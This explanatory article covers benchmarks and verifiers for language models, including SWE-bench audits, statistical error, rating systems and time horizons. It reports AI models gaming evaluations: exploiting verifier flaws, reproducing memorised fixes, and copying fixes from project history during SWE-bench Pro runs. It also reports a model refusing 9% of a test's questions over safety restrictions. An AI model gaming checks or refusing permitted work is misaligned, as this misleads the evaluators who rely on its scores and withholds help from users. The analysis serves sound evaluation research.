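# Measuring progress in language models without a game score: benchmarks, automatic verifiers and how they are gamed

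## Why a language model has no score to play for

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, estimating each time what is likely to come next. One model can answer a medical question, translate a letter, prove a theorem or write software, and developers release new versions every few months. To check whether a new version is better than the last, they test it with questions that have known answers, programming exercises that a computer can check, and pairs of replies for people to compare. A good result is only indirect evidence that the model does what users want, and it can mislead, especially once developers have trained the model to do well on the test.

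Programs that play games are much easier to judge than language models. In Go, the rules determine who won. A computer can apply them with almost no computation, on as many new games as it has time to play, and a program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used these advantages to learn from the rules alone. The program played both sides of each game. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search looked ahead and chose the move. Each game ended with a score of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner better and to favour the moves that the search had preferred. The program played 4.9 million games this way in three days.

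The developers also needed to know whether each retrained network was an improvement. Every 1,000 training steps, the system played the latest network against the best one so far in a 400-game match. The latest network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games, a margin meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Two equally strong players would win about 200 games each, give or take 10, so a network only as good as the old one would pass roughly one time in fifty. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

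Later that year, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the 400-game match between new and old networks. They trained a single network continually, and the resulting program, AlphaZero, still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It seems they could skip the check because the training signal was already the result they cared about.

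To save computing time, even AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, so its own estimate decided the result instead of the board. To check those estimates, the developers made it play one game in ten to the end regardless, and they set the threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won. This check took little computing time because the true result was only some moves away. For most of what a language model does, the true result is hard to obtain, isn't known until months later, or is a matter of opinion.

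Language models can play games too. In August 2025 Google opened Game Arena, a public platform where they play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that it chose games because they offer a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and get harder as the opponents improve. The platform began with chess. In 2026 it added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf because, as Kelly points out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, real decisions rarely come with the complete information of a chessboard. Wins on such a platform are good evidence of how well a model plays, but they don't show whether it also drafts better contracts.

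### The score that training does supply

Language models do have one exact score, which the first and largest stage of their training pushes down. It is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines it as an average over a text of T words:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

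Suppose two models are scored on the last two words of the instruction "Take two tablets". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities they give those words. Model A gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and then "tablets" 0.6, so its loss is 0.51. Model B gives "two" only 0.4 but then "tablets" 0.95. Its losses on the two words are 0.92 and 0.05, which average to 0.48, better than model A's. But if model B gave the remaining 0.6 for the first word to "four", it would most likely write the wrong dose when generating the sentence itself.

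When the computation in the example reaches "tablets", it supplies the correct earlier words, whatever the model would have written in their place. The textbook calls this teacher forcing. Prediction loss therefore measures how well a model continues other people's correct text, but not how well it continues after making its own mistakes.

Loss is a useful score because developers can measure it on any text the model has not seen. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to grade the results. Loss also falls along smooth curves as developers add data and computing power, so they can forecast the loss of a large training run from smaller ones. However, loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the textbook advises comparing only models that split it the same way.

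### What a low loss leaves open

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of its own training. Predicting expert moves and winning at Go were different skills, and researchers could see the difference by having the two programs play each other.

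Averaging the loss over a text can also hide a model's errors. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a standard model copies some string of zeros and ones correctly and with near-certainty at every length, then at great enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. Flipping one digit in a very long string hardly changes the model's output, so the model gets that digit wrong, but the large loss on that digit almost disappears when averaged with the tiny losses on thousands of correct ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small model of their own and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

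They also tested what happens when loss is used to choose which version of a model to keep. They trained a model on strings of up to 16 digits to tell whether each contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses, so a developer choosing by loss would have discarded it. These are toy problems, picked because the rule is simple but models find it hard, so they show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary language.

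There is more direct evidence from real tasks that the average loss discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some abilities level off or decline as models grow, while the average loss keeps improving. A forecasting model that used individual token losses and past accuracy predicted results on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard scaling curves.

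Small differences in accuracy at each step can greatly change how long a task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simplified case in which a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing t steps is then pᵗ, and the length at which it succeeds with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). The model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. The second task is ten times longer, but the log-probability of each step differs by only 0.009, which would be hard to notice in an average over all kinds of text.

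Real models can do worse or better than this arithmetic predicts. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all managed the first step. When models answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models became more likely to make errors when their context contained earlier ones. Models that reasoned first went much further. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

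Developers also train a model further after the prediction stage, and the version with the lowest loss is not always the best one to start from. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights during training. For a one-billion-parameter model with a long training run, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but 0.3 gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after further training. In a graph-reasoning experiment in *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that prediction improved steadily while the model at times assigned less probability to rare but good answers. That probability matters when a developer draws many answers and keeps the best.

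There is still a serious case for loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. If so, loss is a sound way for a laboratory to compare two designs trained on the same data. It is much less useful for comparing models from two companies, because their data differ. Researchers also can't tell in advance which abilities a given loss will bring, and the paper cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. The finding that equal loss means equal ability is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' result, since they also kept the data fixed. Perhaps it holds after the prediction stage but not after further training.

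### Targets and proxies

Suppose a company wants a model that writes working software. That is its *target*, the ability or result that people want. The company cannot wait years to see how well every program works in use, so it measures a *proxy*, something it can count that usually correlates with the target. It might collect 500 programming exercises and record the share for which the model's code passes a set of tests. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is a *benchmark*, and the program that runs the tests and accepts or rejects the code is a *verifier*.

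The company can also use the verdicts to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In Go, the reward was the result of the game.

Prediction loss is also a proxy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that a model with a better loss is not guaranteed to satisfy a verifier more often. The verifier is itself an imperfect measure of the target, since code can pass every test in the set and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter claims only that accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, "can be a useful proxy" for reasoning and factual knowledge.

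### Goodhart's law

The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he observed that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it to steer the economy. Others, including the social scientist Donald Campbell, had made similar remarks a few years earlier, and by 1996 Keith Hoskin was writing of "Goodhart's law" as a general rule about accountability. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its most quoted wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. As it becomes the result everyone expects of students, employers can learn less from it about any one of them.

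Strathern's "target" is the number people try to hit, which is the proxy in the software example. Her statement is stronger than Goodhart's, because he described only a tendency. When people optimize a proxy, it can improve together with the real goal for a long time. How far this continues depends on the kind of errors in the proxy and on how hard people optimize it.

### Three uses of a measure

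A benchmark puts the least pressure on a model when a developer runs it once, after the model is finished, and reports the result. The score then doesn't influence the model, so a flaw in the benchmark only makes the report wrong.

The pressure on a benchmark is stronger when developers use its scores to decide which version of a model to keep. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says developers routinely use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the version to release. By Lambert's account, laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 tests and publish a subset. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of twenty versions, that version may have scored well because it is more able, because it was lucky, or because it happens to suit the benchmark's flaws.

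The pressure on a score is greatest when it is used as the training reward. Each result from the verifier then changes the model, so if the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

AlphaGo Zero used game results in all three ways, at different scales. Its reported strength against the older program came from a single match of 100 games. The 55% rule could be applied to about 700 saved networks in the three-day run, and the reward came from the results of 4.9 million games. The measure remained valid in all three uses because winning more games meant being better at Go.

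For language models, the three uses increasingly share the same software. Lambert describes collections of tasks, each with its own verifier, that developers write once and use both to train a model and to test it. A mistake in a verifier therefore affects both the reward and the reported score. The score rises as the model learns to exploit the mistake, and only a different test can reveal it.

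## How a benchmark turns answers into a number

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark made from bug reports in open-source software. A screened version, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual test for models that write code. A score such as 80% on this version depends on which tasks are in the set, what software runs the model, how many attempts the model gets and how a program grades its work. Some of these choices can change the score by more than the gap between competing models.

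### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Each task comes from the history of one of 12 projects written in the programming language Python. Somebody reported a problem on GitHub, the site where the projects keep their code, and a programmer later fixed it and added tests for the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The model solves the task only if every test passes after the edit. Some of the tests fail on the old code and check that the edit fixes the problem, while the rest already pass and check that it breaks nothing else.

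In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any correct repair passes. In another task, users can set an option in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, but it has no effect. The hidden test for this task passes only if the code gives a warning with one exact wording. The programmers settled on that wording in a discussion the model never sees, so a model could make the option work and still fail.

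To filter out unfair tasks like the scikit-learn one, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team asked 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks. Three people rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to drop it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Part of the gain therefore probably came from removing nearly impossible tasks.

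### The software and hardware around the model

A language model only produces text. To work on a SWE-bench task, it needs a *scaffold*, software that shows it files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, easier subset of the tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one called CodeR. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The prompt's format also affects the score. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model trained with special markers around each message may do very badly without them, and that even the spacing between tokens can shift results.

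The computer that runs the model's code can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the additional resources mostly prevented crashes and the score barely changed. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks by methods that had been impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless both models ran on matching setups.

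Grading also requires deciding how to score partial answers and refusals. SWE-bench gives no credit for a partial repair, while other benchmarks give some credit for partial answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on one test because of its safety restrictions. The model ranked at or near the top when another Claude model answered those questions for it, but much lower when testers counted the refusals as failures.

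### How precise the average is

The final step is usually a plain average. If a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, its score is 80%. But a different set of 500 tasks, drawn from the same kind of bug reports, would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all those that might have been chosen. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

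SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Many reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get them all wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so its standard error may also be larger than 1.8 points.

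Suppose a second model solves 415 of the same 500 tasks, or 83%. If only the two totals are known, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.5 points, and the second model's lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models task by task reduces this error. Suppose both solve the same 390 tasks and both fail the same 75, while the second model alone solves 25 and the first alone solves 10. The 465 tasks on which they agree give no evidence about which model is better, and they no longer add to the error. The standard error of the difference falls to about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the lead, 0.7 to 5.3 points, no longer includes zero.

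This works because mostly the same tasks are hard for different models, and it needs no extra testing if testers publish the result for each task. Few benchmark papers include any such analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and others, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### One attempt or several

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not help, because small differences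 in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a word, and one early change can lead the model to take different steps afterward.

A developer who runs a new model once and sees a 2-point gain may therefore have seen nothing at all. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same experiment implies that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. (Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so half the gain needs four times the runs.)

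Repeating a benchmark reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Developers get the most precision by averaging over several runs and then comparing models task by task.

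Repeated attempts also allow different scores. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solved a task in c out of m runs, testers estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

and average over tasks. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Take a task that a model solved in 3 runs out of 10. Its pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and only 21 of them contain no success, so its pass@5 is 92%. A stricter score, written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For this task pass^5 is zero.

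Bjarnason and colleagues computed all three for DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for programming. It solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. Any of these could appear in a chart as the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The 52.9% is informative if a user has a reliable way to pick the attempt that worked, such as a good set of tests. The 15.5% is more relevant for someone who has to trust the first answer every time.

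### Whether the tasks measure the ability

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and Bean and colleagues applied it in a review of papers on language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large ones.

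SWE-bench partly meets this standard. El Filali and Bedar praise it because programmers fix reported bugs every day. By contrast, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. But SWE-bench covers only a small part of software engineering. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make short repairs to well-known Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can design a new system.

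Two benchmarks can rise and fall together across models without measuring the same skill, because larger models do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested validity using results from a public leaderboard of open models. It applied a standard method from psychology for finding a few hidden abilities that would explain a large table of test scores. The method produced one dominant "ability" that appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Agreement among several "reasoning" benchmarks therefore doesn't establish that they all measure reasoning, though people commonly argue that it does.

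Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, allowing for errors in the tests. Its estimates predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on scaling laws did. That is some evidence that the abilities it found are real, at least for the models on that leaderboard. In medicine, a more direct check is possible. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) uses real clinical data to assess popular medical benchmarks and reports gaps in their validity.

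### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slowdown, OpenAI ran an older model, o3, on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 were defective, although all of them had passed the screening in 2024.

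The most common defect, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a specific detail of the original fix. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the bug report never mentions that name. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the report didn't describe. For example, one SymPy fix addressed three reports, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. A further 5.1% had various other problems.

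The defective 59.4% of the 138 tasks comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet by June 2026 R&D World (2026) was listing scores from 88.6% to 95.5% for Anthropic's models, taken from the company's own reports. A model that scores 95.5% has to pass about 60 of the 82 defective tasks, even if it passes all the others.

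A model can pass a test with a hidden requirement if it has memorized the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them has tests that require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only the task's identification number.

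OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability, and it stopped reporting the score. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the audit found that models had seen some of the answers in training but did not measure how much this raised their scores. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have called a function. Still, above about 84% the score depends increasingly on remembering or guessing unstated requirements, which the benchmark was not meant to measure.

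OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall. Scale AI, a data company, built this benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out a second audit.

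This time an automatic filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers examined the same tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The count could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

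Although 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest honest score is not necessarily 70%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, which lowers scores, but others inflate scores because their tests are so thin that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The audit does not report the net effect on scores.

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 has 58.6% in R&D World's table, while the 80.3% is the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, it did so because some models had copied fixes from the projects' saved history instead of working them out.

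Defects on this scale don't necessarily change which model comes out ahead. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them. Scores rose by as much as 12 points across 19 combinations of model and scaffold, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). If that holds for other benchmarks, a flawed test can still help people choose between models, though it doesn't reliably show how much of the work they can do. The ranking would not hold up where one model had seen more of the answers than another. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

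### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model of how much a single question contributes:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best current models, φ is a curve that peaks at zero, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or become predictable. A question is most useful when its difficulty matches the models' ability, because they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, c exceeds the difficulty of more questions, and fewer questions still distinguish between models.

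On 500 tasks, a model that cuts its failure rate from 20% to 10% gains 10 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. A model that goes from 4% to 2% gains 2 points, less than twice the standard error. Both models halved their failure rate, but comparing their overall scores before and after clearly distinguishes only the first improvement from luck. Defective tasks make this worse because the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, and nobody knows exactly what it is.

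Benchmark authors try to delay saturation by starting with very hard questions. El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark comes out. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields, met that standard, with a best score of 8% on the full set in the paper that introduced it in early 2025. By June 2026, the highest scores in R&D World's table were 59.0% without tools and 64.7% with them. The exam still separated models at that level, but the best scores had passed the middle of its range in about a year and a half.

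Developers then need a new benchmark, which may be small because difficult tasks are expensive to write and check. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three current tests of coding agents, with 132, 66 and 124 tasks. None is a version of SWE-bench. With one attempt per task, a score of 80% on 66 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error from random variation in the answers but not the error from having so few tasks.

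## Putting many tests and models on one scale

When developers replace a saturated benchmark, they lose the comparison with models tested on the old one. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, and on the tests they do share, one of them often scores close to 0% or 100%. Ten points on a chemistry exam also represent a different amount of progress from ten points on SWE-bench, and nobody knows how to convert between them. Researchers have tried to build a common scale from people's votes, the overlap between benchmarks, contests between models, and the time people need for the same work.

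### Ratings from votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023, needs no answer key. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor picks the better reply or calls a tie. The site then has a long list of pairs, most of them with a winner, much like the results of a chess season. Its founders first turned these into ratings with the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, in which a model rated R_A beats a model rated R_B with probability

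P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change it.

Chess organizers update both players' ratings after every game, which makes sense for people whose strength changes. A released model normally stays the same, and updating after every vote would make the ratings depend slightly on the order of the votes. The site therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It has the same curve, but it uses all the recorded votes together to find the set of ratings that makes them most likely. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the ratings predict that A would beat C 76% of the time, even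 if no visitor ever compared A with C.

These ratings don't saturate the way a benchmark does, since a better model can always win more votes. But small leads mean little. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes, and it would take about 4,600 direct votes between the two models for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie.

The bigger weakness is that the votes measure what visitors like. Visitors who ask for a proof can't always tell whether it's correct. They also tend to vote for long, neatly formatted replies, so the site later began to correct for length and formatting. The ratings also depend on which versions of their models companies choose to submit.

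### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Examiners have a similar problem when students take different exams. They solve it with *item response theory*, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The difficulty of a question depends on how able the students who fail it are, and their ability depends in turn on the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. A computer can find the values that best fit all the answers, as long as enough students have questions in common.

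The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, but with a benchmark in place of the opponent and a slope added.

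The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 4, the formula predicts scores of 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense with difficulty 0 and slope 1, it predicts 83% and 93%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 78 percentage points on one test and 10 on the other, so raw scores are a poor measure of progress.

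The researchers chose WinoGrande's round numbers. If they doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, the predicted scores would be identical, so the data can't determine the size of the unit or the position of zero. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the current index. A model at 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the number alone doesn't show what the model could do. Epoch concedes that the values are abstract and publishes curves that convert them into expected scores. The current version combines 41 benchmarks and adds Bayesian modeling to show the uncertainty.

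The method tracks progress well over many years. Ho and colleagues estimated capability without using release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is a little more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but accept for simplicity. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore probably raise Claude's place in the index, even if the models stayed the same.

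Many of the scores that go into the index come from outside testers who used different scaffolds for different models. *Frontier Lag* notes that Epoch takes each model's best result on a benchmark across all settings tried, which should favor models that people have tested in more ways. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little indication of how much better a model would need to be to do well. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

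### Contests between models

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to have models compete against each other, as they do in Google's Game Arena. Organizers can turn the wins and losses into ratings with the same Elo or Bradley-Terry formulas. They could also invent a contest in which one model writes a programming puzzle, proves that it can solve it, and scores a point if its opponent can't. The puzzles would be new, so neither model could have memorized the answers.

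Mathematicians once held contests of this kind. In 1535 Antonio Fiore and Niccolò Tartaglia set each other thirty problems. All of Fiore's were cubic equations of one type, which his teacher had secretly taught him to solve. Tartaglia worked out the method shortly before the deadline and won easily. If he hadn't, Fiore could have beaten a better mathematician with a single trick. A model that had learned to write one kind of awkward puzzle could beat a more able opponent in the same way.

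A single rating can also misrepresent the results. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, which can happen when each one's style suits it against one opponent. If each pair plays the same number of games, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, even though one side wins 70% of the games. Ratings also don't change when every contestant improves by the same amount, unless the organizers keep some old models playing.

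### METR's time horizon

The units of all these scales are arbitrary. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, chose a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success.

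The study began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them ask for one small decision, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, which a person makes within about 30 seconds. The rest take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

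METR timed people on most of the tasks. For the longer ones, it used professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If nobody had been timed completing a task, researchers estimated its length.

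Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. The final step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. For each model, a computer finds the 50% horizon h, which is the task length at which p is 50%, and the slope β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one from item response theory, but here task difficulty comes from timing people, while Epoch infers it from the models' own scores.

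Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. For 80% success, 1/q − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099, which is then multiplied by 12 hours. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs fairly reliable work, and it depends as much on the slope as on the 50% horizon.

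For 99% success the formula gives about 20 seconds, but this figure has no practical meaning. In a January 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

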